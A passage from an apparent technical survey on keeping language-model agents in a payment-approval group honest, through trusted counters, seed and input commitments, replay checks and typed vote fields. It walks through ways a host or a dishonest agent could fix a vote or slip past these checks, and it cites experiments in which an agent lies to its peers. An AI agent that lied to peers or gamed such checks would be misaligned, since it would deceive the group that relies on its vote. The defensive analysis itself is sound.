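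1. Group B crashes at the start, and the sender broadcasts an approval. Only f participants have failed, so the protocol must still work, and group C delivers the approval.
2. Group C crashes at the start, and the sender broadcasts a rejection. Group B delivers the rejection.
3. Group A is Byzantine. It behaves towards C exactly as in the first run and towards B exactly as in the second. The network delays all messages between B and C until both have delivered something.

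In the third run, C sees exactly what it saw in the first run, so it delivers the approval. B sees what it saw in the second, so it delivers the rejection. Two correct groups have delivered different messages, so the protocol has failed.

Signatures do not help, because A signed both messages. B and C could prove this by comparing the messages, but the comparison would come too late. C cannot wait to hear from B first, because in the first run B has crashed and C would wait forever. A trusted counter prevents the third run because A cannot sign both messages for the same slot.

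A counter without transferable authentication is not enough either. Decentralized Thoughts, a blog about distributed computing, gives an example with three parties. Suppose A sends a rejection to B and C, but the copy for C is delayed. B tells C about the rejection. C must accept B's word, because A may have crashed and C might never hear from it directly. Now suppose A sent an approval and B is lying. C sees the same thing as before, so it delivers a rejection while A delivers an approval.

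B has not equivocated in this story, because it told only one lie to one peer, and no rule about numbering B's messages would stop that. A digital signature would stop it, since B could not produce a rejection signed by A. According to the post, A could also have waited to hear what C had received, so a task weaker than reliable broadcast may still be possible without signatures.

With both properties, a simple protocol works. When B first receives a valid signed vote from A for round 7, it forwards the vote to everyone and delivers it. Every valid copy contains the same vote, and only one correct recipient needs to forward it. Leinweber and Hartenstein (2025), in *Not eXactly Byzantine*, note that reliable broadcast with trusted hardware needs only n > f, so it works however many members are faulty.

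The group needs the larger size, n ≥ 2f + 1, when it has to turn several votes into one decision. As in the payment group, the members act on n − f votes, and any two sets of n − f voters must share at least one member. Without a counter, the two sets must share at least f + 1 members, which requires n ≥ 3f + 1.

Clement and colleagues also give a method for converting any protocol that tolerates f crashes into one that tolerates f Byzantine members, with the same number of participants. It requires more than a counter and signatures, since each receiver also replays the sender's inputs to check the sender's output. They call the method "clearly not a practical strategy" without further optimization.

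### Weak agreement, strong agreement and partitions

The saving applies only to what Ben-David and Nayak call weak Byzantine agreement, in which the correct members must reach the same decision but a faulty member may have proposed it. Strong agreement also requires that a correct member proposed the decision, and it still needs n ≥ 3f + 1 in an asynchronous network.

Suppose that a payment group has three members. A wants to approve a payment, B wants to reject it, and nobody has heard from C. Since C may have crashed, A and B have to decide without it. If they approve the payment, A may turn out to be faulty, while C was only slow and also wanted to reject it. The group would then have approved a payment that both correct members opposed. If they reject the payment, B may turn out to be the faulty member, and the group may have rejected a payment that both A and C wanted to approve.

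Nobody voted twice here, so a counter makes no difference. The faulty member does not have to be malicious, because it could vote normally and then crash. A group that wants strong agreement can keep a fourth member, or it can use just three members with digital signatures if it can rely on a known limit on message delays.

Trusted counters also cannot get messages through a divided network. Ben-David and Nayak define a property called unidirectionality, which requires that whenever two correct members send each other a message in the same round, at least one receives the other's message before starting the next round. They prove that trusted logs and counters cannot guarantee this when f is greater than 1.

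Suppose two members of a group of five may fail, and the network delays everything that D and E send. D and E each hear from A, B and C, and each has to move on without the other, which may have crashed. Both are honest and neither has sent conflicting messages, but neither knows how the other voted.

Groups with at most one faulty member are an exception, because each agent can wait for messages from all but one of the group. For instance, A must hear from D or E before it continues, and can forward what it heard. A payment group with three or four members could therefore overcome this limit by adding a round of forwarding.

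Hardware that provides shared memory does not have this limit. Suppose each member has a region of memory that only it can write to but everybody can read. In each round, a member writes its message first and then reads all the others. Whichever of D and E writes last sees what the other wrote. *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement* (2019) uses such memory to build reliable broadcast with n ≥ 2f + 1. Aguilera and colleagues built uBFT on the same principle, and it can agree on a request in about 10 microseconds. That speed would make little difference to A, whose model takes far longer to produce a vote. The group would also have to trust whoever runs the shared memory.

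### Counters in current systems

Recent systems still use trusted counters much as Levin and colleagues proposed. *Fides* (Xie, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for replicated databases and blockchains that works with n = 2f + 1 in an asynchronous network. In each round, every member proposes a block of transactions, and a counter inside its TEE gives the block a unique signed number. The counter requires a certificate that the member has received at least f + 1 valid blocks from the previous round. This ties the numbers to the rounds, so each member can produce at most one valid block per round. Fides processed up to 400,000 transactions per second across distant data centers.

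NxBFT, Leinweber and Hartenstein's system, requires an unbroken sequence instead. Each TEE signs a message together with the current counter value, then increases the counter by one. Receivers accept only one message per value and process a sender's messages in order. NxBFT also tolerates any faulty minority.

Both systems still need a single counter per member. Xie and colleagues leave rollback attacks to other defences. *Pallas and Aegis*, by Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues, addresses copied and restarted counters by allowing each member only one active TEE instance at a time. In NxBFT, a member that restarts gets a new key, and every other member must take part before the group accepts the new key, because a smaller quorum might miss a message that one honest member had already accepted under the old one.

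These systems show that counters are fast enough for demanding uses, but their members run ordinary deterministic software. Leinweber and Hartenstein also assume that operators do not manipulate the application. The payment group cannot assume this about A's host, which controls what the model reads.

### The host still chooses the vote

The main objection to relying on the counter alone is that the host can choose which vote to bind. If it wants a rejection, it can rerun A's model until it gets one, without calling the trinket. It then binds the rejection to round 7 and sends it to every peer, so they all see the same vote.

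If the host can also change the prompt, it may not need to repeat anything. If the model runs outside a TEE, the host can write "reject" itself. In a three-member group where B wants to approve and C wants to reject, A casts the deciding vote, so the host controls whether the supplier gets paid.

Chun and colleagues accept this limit. A2M guarantees that a machine gives a single response, "even if that response is undetectably faulty". Supporters of the counter can reply that a Byzantine agreement protocol already allows for f members that vote arbitrarily. If A's host manipulates A's vote, A is one of those f members, and the group can still reach a common decision.

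This is a good reply when few hosts have a reason to interfere. It is weaker when every member runs its own agent and has a stake in the payment, because all the hosts may then choose their agents' votes. Everybody would still see the same votes, since reliable broadcast works with any number of faulty senders, but the outcome would reflect what the hosts wanted. That may be acceptable if each agent is there to represent its operator, but it defeats the purpose if the group admitted A because it trusted a particular model's judgment.

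The host can also wait to see how B and C vote before it binds A's vote. Levin and colleagues mention a similar form of cheating in games where players are supposed to move at the same time. The group can prevent this by having every agent first send a signed hash of its vote and reveal the vote only after all the hashes have arrived. Each agent should add a random string before hashing, or its peers could work out a one-word vote by hashing both options.

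Exchanging hashes stops the host from reacting to the other votes, though the host can still refuse to reveal A's vote. The host can also run the model 30 times beforehand and select one vote, since the trinket receives only the hash of the selected vote and has no record of the other 29.

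## The case that seed, inputs and counter must all be committed

Picking one vote out of 30 runs and sending it to every peer is not equivocation, but proponents of a stricter standard want to rule it out too. They think B, C and D should accept a vote only if they can establish that the attested agent would have produced exactly that vote from what it had read. A must therefore commit to its inputs and seed as well as a counter value.

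### Consistency and integrity

This view has a formal basis in Clement and colleagues' method for converting a crash-tolerant protocol into a Byzantine-tolerant one. They put a layer of software between each participant's program and the network. The layer discards any message that a correct participant could not have sent, so a misbehaving participant looks to the others like one that has crashed.

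Signatures identify who sent a message, but the layer must also enforce consistency and integrity. Consistency means that any two correct recipients see the same history of the sender, or one sees only the beginning of the history the other sees. A counter can provide this. Integrity means that each message is what the sender's program outputs when it processes a sequence of valid messages.

Each condition can hold without the other. If the host types "reject" and binds it to round 7, everybody sees one history, but the vote did not come from A's program. The host could instead run two copies of A on different genuine messages, so that one approves and the other rejects. Each vote then follows from what that copy received, but A has two histories. In Civit and colleagues' terms, a counter stops equivocation and an integrity check stops evasion.

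To make integrity checkable, A attaches its transcript to each vote. When C receives the vote, it goes through these steps:

1. Check A's signature on the whole bundle, and check that the vote's number matches the length of the transcript.
2. Check the signature on every message that the transcript lists as received or sent.
3. Start a fresh copy of A's program in its initial state, feed it the received messages in order, and confirm that it outputs the messages A sent.
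4. Apply the same checks to every message A received, so that a vote based on an invalid message from B fails as well.

C delivers the vote only if all the checks pass. These checks take a lot of computation, partly because C starts from the beginning each time. Over 100 rounds, C would replay 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 of A's votes instead of 100. Clement and colleagues suggest reusing earlier verifications and letting participants agree on checkpoints.

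Each transcript also contains earlier ones. With four agents, A's vote in round 7 includes three votes from round 6, each of which includes three from round 5, and so on down to 3⁶ = 729 copies of votes from round 1. At most four of those are different, so A should send hashes of earlier votes and let C fetch only the votes it has not seen.

Nesting can also leave C waiting forever. *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement*, which prevents equivocation through shared memory instead of a counter, describes a case where A and B are both faulty. A signs two different messages for one slot, so no correct participant delivers either. B then claims to have received one of them and includes it in its transcript. If C tries to confirm this by waiting for A's message, the message may never arrive. The paper adds an operation that looks for a completed proof of delivery and returns "false" if it finds none.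 A trinket's signed record avoids the wait because it is sent with the message and C can check it immediately.

Civit and colleagues make evasion harmless with a related construction, in which a message has no effect on its recipient until the recipient has established a correct history behind it. This works even if every other participant is faulty, but it can multiply traffic by a factor that grows with n².

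### Adding the seed to the inputs

Clement and colleagues model a participant as an automaton, whose current state and latest received message determine its next state and what it sends. This describes a database well, but a sampled language model's output also depends on the seed.

If C replays A's context with its own seed, it gets a different vote 18 percent of the time, so it would often reject an honest vote. If C instead accepts any vote the model could have produced, the check excludes almost nothing, because the softmax gives every token some probability.

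Recording the seed solves this by making it one more input in m = F(w, x, s), so A is an automaton again and C can check the vote itself. But the conversion method assumes that inputs from outside the group, such as client requests, are valid. If the host supplies the seed as an outside input, it can search for a seed that produces a rejection, record that seed truthfully and pass every check. The record must therefore also prove where the seed came from.

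A verifiable random function can provide such a proof. It works like a hash that needs a secret key. A applies its key to some text, such as "vote on paying this invoice, round 7", and gets a number that looks random to anyone without the key. A also gets a short proof that this number is the only correct result for that text. Anyone can check the proof with A's public key, so A cannot substitute a seed it likes better.

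Backes, Druschel and colleagues (2009), in *CSAR*, describe a technique that lets an auditor confirm that a machine generated a series of random numbers correctly up to a given point, while later numbers remain unpredictable. They applied it to a server that used random sampling to calculate bills. A would benefit from the same secrecy, since a supplier who knew A's seed for next month could word an invoice to suit that seed.

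### Fixing the inputs before the seed

A genuine seed does not help much if the host can still change the inputs. If the protocol derives the seed from A's prompt, the host can get a new random draw by adding spaces. The same is true when the noise depends on all the text so far. Applying a verifiable random function to the prompt has the same weakness if the host can call the function repeatedly.

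Deriving the seed from the slot's name stops these redraws, because the prompt no longer affects the seed. But a host that knows the seed in advance can tailor the prompt to it. Suppose the seed gives u = 0.37 in the interval method, so that A rejects only if the prompt brings the probability of approval below 0.37. If A votes with a single token and that probability starts at 0.9, adding a space is very unlikely to lower it enough, so the host would have to slant the prompt noticeably. If A reasons for 1,000 tokens first, however, the extra space may change an early token and everything after it, so each edit is almost as good as a fresh draw.

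The remedy is to fix the inputs before anyone, including the host, can know the seed. A public randomness beacon makes this possible. It is a network of independent servers that jointly publish a new random number on a fixed schedule. Nobody can predict or change the number unless enough of the servers collude.

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, use a beacon to stop the owner of a private dataset from choosing which items an auditor sees. In their protocol, NoCherry, the owner commits to hashes of all the items, and a later beacon value selects the sample. A could follow the same order in round 7:

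1. Assemble the context, hash it, and have the trinket bind the hash to the number 7 on a counter reserved for inputs.
2. Send the signed hash to the peers, who return signed receipts only if the beacon has not yet published the value for this vote.
3. When the beacon publishes its value b, compute the seed s = H(b, A's key, session, slot), where H is a hash function.
4. Run the model once, bind the vote to the number 7 on the counter for votes, and send it to everybody.

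Including the key, session and slot gives each agent and each vote a different seed. The receipts prove that the host did not choose the inputs after seeing b. A receipt from any one peer is enough if at most one member of the group is faulty, because if A is faulty, that peer is honest. The peer's clock must also be roughly right.

The group must agree in advance which beacon value to use. If each peer took the next value published after A's hash reached it, B and C could get different seeds and accept different votes. Karamuk and colleagues measured this with three servers. When a submission's arrival times at the servers had a spread of σ seconds, the servers used different beacon values in about σ/3 of trials, so a spread of 0.3 seconds would cause a split about one time in ten.

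NoCherry avoids this by having the owner name the current beacon round when signing. Every server then uses the value from two rounds later or rejects the submission. In 630 trials, no two servers that accepted a submission disagreed. The servers rejected more than half of the submissions, but the researchers had deliberately delayed many of those. The beacon publishes every three seconds, so A would wait three to six seconds for its seed. An invoice can wait that long, but A would lose its vote in that round if its hash arrived late.

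The host can still try to abandon a draw. It learns b when everyone else does, runs the model, and if it dislikes the vote, it can claim that A crashed and ask to restart with a slightly different context. Karamuk and colleagues calculate how much such retries help a dishonest data owner. If ten of 1,000 items are flawed, a 10 percent sample has a 35 percent chance of missing every flaw. With five attempts, the chance that at least one sample misses them all is 88 percent.

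NoCherry therefore accepts only one commitment under each name that the owner and auditor have agreed on. The auditor asks the servers directly what they hold rather than relying on the owner's report. In the payment group, the input counter serves a similar purpose. Once A has bound a context to the number 7, it must send the vote that follows from that context or have no vote in round 7, so the host can suppress A's vote but can't replace it with a different one.

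### What the record contains

A complete record for round 7 would have nine items. A can summarize its inputs with a hash chain, in which each hash also covers the one before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, x_i),

where x_i is the i-th input. The last hash changes if anyone alters, removes or reorders an earlier entry. The table shows what goes wrong if the group leaves out one item and keeps the rest.

| Missing item | What the host can do | Result |
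|---|---|---|
| Instance key registered with the group | Run a second copy of A with its own counters | Conflicting votes |
| Session | Send C a genuine round 7 vote from an earlier payment decision | Conflicting votes |
| Counter values | Commit to two contexts and complete a valid record for each | Conflicting votes |
| Hash of the weights and code | Run another model, or a sampler that turns the same seed into a different token | One vote, from the wrong program |
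| Sampling settings | Change the settings until the seed gives the vote it wants | One vote, chosen by the host |
| Hash chain of inputs | Try other contexts after learning the seed | One vote, chosen by the host |
| Seed with proof | Search for a seed that gives the vote it wants | One vote, chosen by the host |
| Output | Make the peers compute the vote themselves, which can give different results near a tie | Occasional conflicting votes |
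| Intended recipients | Leave out D and later deny that D should have received the vote | A missing vote |

The row on code matters because the same seed can produce different tokens in different programs. Karvonen and colleagues note that some software from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, uses the interval method instead of vLLM's Gumbel noise.

Settings matter for a similar reason. Many programs apply a top-p cutoff, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set total. With a cutoff of 0.8, A would approve with any seed, because approval alone has a probability of 0.9.

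The table also shows that a careful counter-only design already includes most of the items that prevent conflicting votes, such as the instance key, session and counter. The two schools disagree mainly about the weights, settings, inputs and seed, which determine whether the single vote is the one A should have cast.

### Three ways to check the record

The method that requires the least work is to have attested code enforce the record. A program in A's TEE collects the inputs, waits for the beacon, runs the model once and signs the result. Madsen shows that in arbitrary distributed algorithms, TEEs can turn Byzantine faults into omission faults, in which a participant only fails to send or receive some messages. The peers need neither the weights nor the transcript, and they can check an attestation in a fraction of a second. But they still depend on A's hardware. If a host can forge an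 attestation, it can also invent the output, and the peers would have no way to notice.

Replay removes most of that dependence, because the peers recompute the vote themselves. *Accountable Virtual Machines*, by Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, applies a similar idea to ordinary software. The software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps records its operator cannot later disown, and auditors can use those records to check whether it behaved as intended. A later audit would identify a dishonest host but not recover the payment, so the group should replay important votes before acting on them.

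The peers also need A's weights, which rules out replay for most commercial models unless the provider does the checking. Replay also adds computation, and if each of four agents replays the other three agents' votes, the group does four times as much work. Long outputs are faster to check than to generate, since a verifier can feed the whole text through the model at once. Karvonen and colleagues report that checking this way often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does.

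The group could save more by replaying a random sample of votes, but this works only against a host that cheats often. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that checking 10 percent of items catches at least one of 50 bad items more than 99 percent of the time, but a single bad item only 10 percent of the time. A host that cheated only once, on a large invoice, would usually go undetected.

The most private method is a zero-knowledge proof, which would let A prove that m = F(w, x, s) without revealing the weights or the context. The peers would check the proof without running the model, but producing it is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that took 986 seconds to generate commitments and then 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. They also cite a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

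At those speeds, proving a one-token vote would take between 13 and 44 minutes, not counting the commitments, and proving 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 19 days with the faster system and 61 with the slower one. An invoice can usually wait 44 minutes, so a proof may suit an occasional short vote by a small model. It would not suit an agent that reasons at length, unless newer systems are thousands of times faster. The proof would have to cover the random draw as well as the calculation of the scores.

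Some schemes that need less computation, where A sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations along with its output, have the same gap. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the fingerprint shows that the model processed a text, not that it generated it. The host could write "reject" itself, run the word through the model and obtain a valid fingerprint.

### How much freedom a tolerance leaves

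Replay gives a clear answer if the arithmetic repeats exactly. If it does not, the verifier has to decide which differences to forgive. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, measures how far the claimed token is from the one the verifier would have chosen with the same seed:

δ = (z_v + T · g_v) − (z_c + T · g_c).

Here v is the verifier's token and c is the claimed one, while z, T and g are the scores, temperature and Gumbel noise as before. If the two tokens match, δ is zero. The verifier caps very large values of δ and then averages over many tokens. It computes each δ from the text that A produced, so one early mismatch does not spoil the rest of the comparison.

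With a shared seed, fewer than 2 percent of tokens differ, and those usually have only two or three possible alternatives. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, 100 to 500 tokens were typically enough to detect a wrong seed or a model with weights compressed to 4 bits. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect.

They warn that a single token usually carries too little information for a reliable decision, which is a problem for a one-token vote. With the seed that gave "approve" noise of 0.0 and "reject" noise of 2.8, the totals are about 2.2 and 2.8, so A should reject. If the host claims an approval, δ is about 0.6, roughly nine times the typical shift that Cooper and colleagues measured between GPU types, so C has good reason to be suspicious. If δ were 0.05, C could not tell cheating from rounding.

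Suppose the peers accept any vote with δ no greater than a tolerance τ. The host can then choose either vote whenever the two totals are within τ of each other. At T = 1, with approval probability p, this happens for a share of seeds equal to about

2τ · p(1 − p).

For τ = 0.1, the share is 1.8 percent when p is 0.9 and 5 percent when p is 0.5. If the host has to fix the inputs first, it cannot aim for these seeds, so in most rounds it has no choice.

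Long reasoning gives the host many more texts to choose from. Suppose one token in 100 is close enough to a tie for two choices to pass. A text of 1,000 tokens then has about ten such points. Each choice leads to a different continuation, so there are about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 acceptable texts. If A's vote varies among them as it does among random draws, the host will almost certainly find both an approval and a rejection. Averaging δ would not expose this, because honest runs can contain a similar number of small mismatches.

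The peers can close this gap by requiring exact arithmetic, with software such as Vosti on an agreed type of chip, and setting τ to zero. If they cannot do that, they still need the counter on the output, even when the inputs and seed are recorded. Without it, the host could send B one acceptable text and C a conflicting one, and both would pass replay.

### Privacy

To replay A's vote, the peers have to read everything that A read. In the payment group, this might include the supplier's bank details, confidential instructions from A's operator, or a message that D meant only for A.

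The hash chain alone does not reveal these if A adds a random string, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it, as it would for a hashed vote. NoCherry salts every item separately so that the owner can reveal one without exposing the others. A could use the same technique to prove that the supplier's confirmation was in its context. But C could not replay the model from that one entry, because the vote depends on the whole context.

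The group could instead give the full transcript to a single auditor, or replay the vote inside another TEE that reports only whether it matches. Either choice adds a party or machine that everyone has to trust.

Public seeds also make votes predictable. If B knows A's weights and context, it can compute A's vote as soon as the beacon publishes b, before A has sent anything. A can prevent this by combining b with the output of a verifiable random function under its own secret key. B does not know the key, so it cannot predict the vote. A's host might know the key, but it still has to fix the inputs before it learns b. The peers can check the seed afterwards using A's proof.

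### Inputs that the host chose

A complete record proves which inputs A read, but not that they were the right ones. Clement and colleagues' definition of integrity assumes that outside inputs are valid, but the host controls most of A's inputs. The host can add a line telling A to distrust this supplier, then commit to the context on time and use the genuine seed. A then rejects the invoice, and every check passes.

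Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in NoCherry. A sample can show the quality of the items the owner committed to, but it can't show whether the owner left any out.

Privacy makes the added line harder to catch. A peer that replays the vote can read the line and object to it, but one that relies on attested code or a zero-knowledge proof sees only a hash. That peer can't catch the line unless the code or the proof also checks the context against rules the group has approved.

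The group can limit the host's influence by specifying the context in advance. For round 7, the context might be an approved system prompt, the invoice with the supplier's signature, and the signed messages from round 6 in a fixed order, which leaves the host nothing to write. But messages can be late or lost, so the rules have to let A proceed without a message from one of its peers, and the host can claim that any one of the three messages never arrived.

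This leaves the host four permitted contexts: the complete one and three that each omit one message. The host has to choose before it knows the seed, but it can first run the model on all four to see which makes a rejection most likely. If leaving out D's message lowers the probability of approval from 0.9 to 0.6, the host can make a rejection four times as likely without writing any of the prompt itself.

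## What non-equivocation leaves undone in natural language

A vote of "approve" or "reject" is the easiest kind of message to bind, but language-model agents usually write sentences, and a hash covers only the characters in a sentence. The rule m = m′ for two valid messages in one slot requires them to match byte for byte. A full record of inputs and seed has the same limit, because replay checks only whether A's program produces the same string again.

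### Same meaning, different words

Suppose A's program calls the model separately for each peer and writes "I approve this invoice" for B and "This invoice is fine to pay" for C. The hashes differ, so the trinket does not bind the second text, and C receives no valid vote. With ordinary signatures, B and C could compare the two texts and conclude that A had equivocated, even though both texts mean the same thing. A avoids this if it writes the message once and sends the same text to both peers.

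Copying does not help when the group has to match messages from different agents. If B, C and D all approve in their own words, no two of their messages are identical, and a protocol that waits for matching votes never finishes. Comparing hashes does not show whether two different texts are similar. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* reports a test in which an auditor held only a group's committed record and had to tell faithful restatements of the group's conclusion from corrupted ones. The auditor did no better than chance when the record was a hash. When the record was an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, the auditor caught 21 percent of the corrupted statements and wrongly rejected 5 percent of the faithful ones.

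Software can also judge directly whether two texts agree. The system in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) uses embeddings, exact matching or a language model as the judge. Such judges are fairly good. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1 agreed with human annotators 91 percent of the time on whether two short descriptions recorded the same facts. But B, C and D must all reach the same verdict on whether A equivocated. If B's judge finds a conflict and C's does not, the group must settle that disagreement too.

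A similarity cutoff has another weakness, because two texts can each be close to a third without being close to each other. The protocol in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* treats two texts as close if the angle between their embeddings is at most 0.65 radians, or 37 degrees. In a chain of five texts, each within 37 degrees of the next, the first and last can be as much as 149 degrees apart. In the tests, 5 of the 73 groups of texts that the software accepted were connected only through chains of close pairs, though no group spanned more than about 55 degrees. Requiring equality avoids this problem, which is one reason to keep that requirement.

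### Same words, different meanings

Suppose A sends "Finalize the invoice" to all three peers. B saves the invoice as a finished record, and C pays it. Both hold the same string under the same number, and replay confirms that A's model generated it, yet B and C have acted on different readings. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents abstain when they should, includes tasks that use "finalize" and others that use "clear", which could mean archiving notifications or deleting them. A model sometimes chose the less risky reading without detecting the other, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck".

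Words for probability cause similar trouble. If A writes that a duplicate is "unlikely", B may take this to mean 5 percent and C 25 percent, and only one of them may accept the risk. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 11 such expressions on 19 models and found that the models interpreted them differently. Asking for an explanation made each model more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models.

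C could ask A what it meant, as a travel agent asks which Springfield a customer wants to fly to. That example comes from *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 protocols for communication between agents. Most of the protocols specify message formats in detail but offer little support for clarifying a request or confirming that both sides understood it. C also has to notice that the message is ambiguous. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) points out that two models can find different sets of valid answers to the same question, and a model that finds only one answer has no alternative reading to ask about.

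A clarification is also a new message, so A could explain itself one way to C and another way to B. The protocol should give the clarification its own slot and require A to send it to every peer.

### Contradictions in separate slots

In round 6, B asks A whether the goods arrived, and A answers that they came on Monday. C asks A whether the supplier owes a refund, and A answers that it does, because nothing was delivered. The protocol allows both questions and gives each its own slot. Non-equivocation restricts only messages that share a slot, so both answers are valid under the protocol.

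With a counter that requires an unbroken sequence, C could at least tell that A had signed something else and insist on seeing it. A full transcript would also contain both answers. Either way, C would have the evidence, but someone would still have to read it and recognize the contradiction. That is easy here but much harder when the conflict follows only from several statements taken together.

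A could also send C a message outside the protocol, with no number or signature. Ordinary software can discard such a message, but a language model that has read it may be influenced by it even if instructed to ignore it. C's program would therefore have to remove the text before it reaches the model.

The group could define slots by question, so that A may give only one answer to "Did the goods for this invoice arrive?" This works for questions the designers anticipated, but part of the appeal of natural language is that agents can raise questions nobody listed.

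### A binding field beside free text

The usual repair is to split the message into a typed field and free text. The typed field accepts only certain values, such as "approve" or "reject" for a named invoice and round, and the group binds this field and acts on it. The free text explains the vote and commits A to nothing. *Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2026) similarly compares structured outputs instead of raw text and requires at least one criterion that a machine can decide without ambiguity.

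The idea is older than language models. KQML, an agent language from the 1990s, labelled each message with an act such as "tell" or "ask-if", and the later FIPA-ACL standard defined 22 such acts. According to *CoordX Types* (2026), neither specified the language of the message content. FIPA also defined its acts partly through the sender's beliefs and intentions, which another agent cannot check. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) attributes the failure of that first generation to these uncheckable definitions, the heavy shared vocabularies the systems needed, and the systems' poor fit with the web. A field for votes avoids the problem of checking beliefs because it records only what A said.

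*GenCoord* (2026) describes a current version in which two agents discuss a task freely while structured markers identify exactly what each proposes and accepts.

Experimental evidence supports short, restricted formats. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* compared three ways for agents to report on the same eight claims about climate science. With free-text reasons, the typical honest report lay 0.430 radians from the center of the honest reports. Fixed slots for items such as the key quantity and scope reduced this distance to 0.329, and answers of at most six words reduced it to 0.020. Reports with corrupted reasoning stayed at about 0.67 to 0.69 in all three formats. The honest short answers were nearly identical strings, so an ordinary hash would have been enough to compare them.

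Using only the typed field to decide the verdict loses surprisingly little. The paper's protocol has n agents, of which f may be dishonest, and it can require their reasons to be similar as well as their verdicts. To guarantee that the verdict is the one held by a majority of the honest agents, the group with similar reasons must have more than (n + f)/2 members. With ten agents and two dishonest ones, that means at least seven. At most three agents can then hold other verdicts, so the winner leads by at least four votes, more than the two dishonest agents could account for. Counting verdicts alone gives the same guarantee. In 50 test tasks, the two rules accepted the same ones.

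The typed field leaves out the reasons for a verdict, so two groups can reach the same verdict on incompatible grounds and leave identical records. If A approves an invoice because the goods arrived and B approves it because B mistakes it for a credit note, the record shows only two approvals. In one of the paper's simulated attacks, an agent kept the verdict "refute" but wrote that the evidence supported the claim, and the protocol accepted it.

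The format also leaves out conditions. For example, neither permitted value lets A approve only if C confirms the exchange rate. The designers can add a third value for this, but they cannot anticipate every condition. They must also define what "approve" triggers, or it will have the same problem as "finalize", though they only have to define it once.

Free-text comments can still divide the group even though they bind nobody. A could send everyone the vote "approve" but tell B that the supplier has confirmed the bill and tell C that it looks like a duplicate. B and C receive the same vote, but they read different comments before choosing their next votes. The group can prevent this by hashing the comment and vote together, so that everyone receives the same comment. It could also withhold comments until everyone has voted, but then the agents could not learn from one another.

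### One lie for everybody

None of these measures stops A from telling every peer the same lie, for example that the supplier confirmed the invoice when the supplier had told A it was a duplicate. The attestation, signature and counter are all valid. If the peers replay the model on the committed inputs and seed, they get the same false sentence, because the model wrote it. A peer could catch the lie by reading the inputs.

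*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested how language models respond to this kind of lie. Four models played the Stag Hunt, a game in which each player hunts either stag or hare. A player who hunts hare always earns 3 points. Stag hunters earn 10 each if all four players choose stag, and nothing otherwise. Before choosing, each player broadcast one word to the rest. In the main test, one player always announced "stag" and then hunted hare.

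Without the liar, all four players hunted stag in 77 percent of rounds. With the liar, this could never happen. In the first round, 98 percent of the honest players' choices were stag, but this fell to 43 percent in the second round and 38 percent in the fifth. They earned an average of 1.5 points per round, half of what they would have earned by always hunting hare. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama kept trying to cooperate and earned only 0.45 points per round.

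The liar gave every player the same word, so a trusted counter would have changed nothing. The players had all the evidence they needed after one round, but many did not act on it.

Dishonest agents can also exploit a voting rule without contradicting themselves. In one of the climate tasks, eight honest agents split 5 to 3 in favor of "insufficient evidence". Two dishonest agents voted "support", which tied the vote at 5 to 5, and the protocol's published tie-break rule chose "support". The fix was to require a lead of at least one vote.

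How much evidence can liars destroy when nobody can forge a signature? Mallick and Chebolu (2026), in *What Information Survives Authenticated Byzantine Communication?*, proved an exact answer in November. In their model, each member of a group makes T private observations that bear on a yes-or-no question, and one honest member has to work out the answer from its own observations and the others' signed reports. Up to f of the other members may lie. With the best possible protocol, the probability of a wrong answer shrinks roughly as e^(−ΛT). If every member can talk directly to every other, then

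Λ = min C(V \ U), taken over all sets U of at most 2f other members.

Here V is the whole group, and C measures how quickly the error would shrink for someone who could see all the remaining members' observations. The worst case is therefore as bad as losing 2f sources, even though only f members lie.

The payment group shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose each agent has privately checked T past invoices to find out whether a supplier overbills, and D has to decide. A reports results that suggest overbilling, and B reports results that suggest honesty. D cannot tell whether the supplier is honest and A invented its results, or the supplier overbills and B invented its results. D is therefore left with C's results and its own. If all four samples are equally informative, D needs twice as many invoices for the same confidence.

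Signatures do not help, because A and B sign their own reports in both cases. Mallick and Chebolu allow liars to send different statements to different members, but their proof does not need this. A liar in the proof behaves like an honest member with false observations and at most stays silent towards some of the others, so a counter would not restore the lost evidence.

The theorem also shows that D can rely on its own observations, since no liar can take them away. The group can do better if someone other than the agent reporting the evidence has signed it. For example, if the supplier signs its confirmation, A can withhold it but cannot forge one.

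### Experiments on agreement among model agents

Researchers have also tested whether groups of language-model agents can reach agreement. In most of these tests, the simulator delivers the same message to every agent, so no agent can equivocate. These tests therefore cannot measure the harm that equivocation does, but they show failures that non-equivocation would not prevent.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) explicitly barred equivocation. Each agent started with a number from 0 to 50, and in each round it sent everybody an integer with a written justification. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number.

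In experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs without Byzantine agents succeeded. The rate was 46.6 percent for groups of four and 33.3 percent for groups of 16. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent. Mentioning that Byzantine agents might be present lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent. When one real Byzantine agent was added to eight honest ones, the success rate collapsed. Most failed runs timed out, and the honest agents rarely settled on a wrong value.

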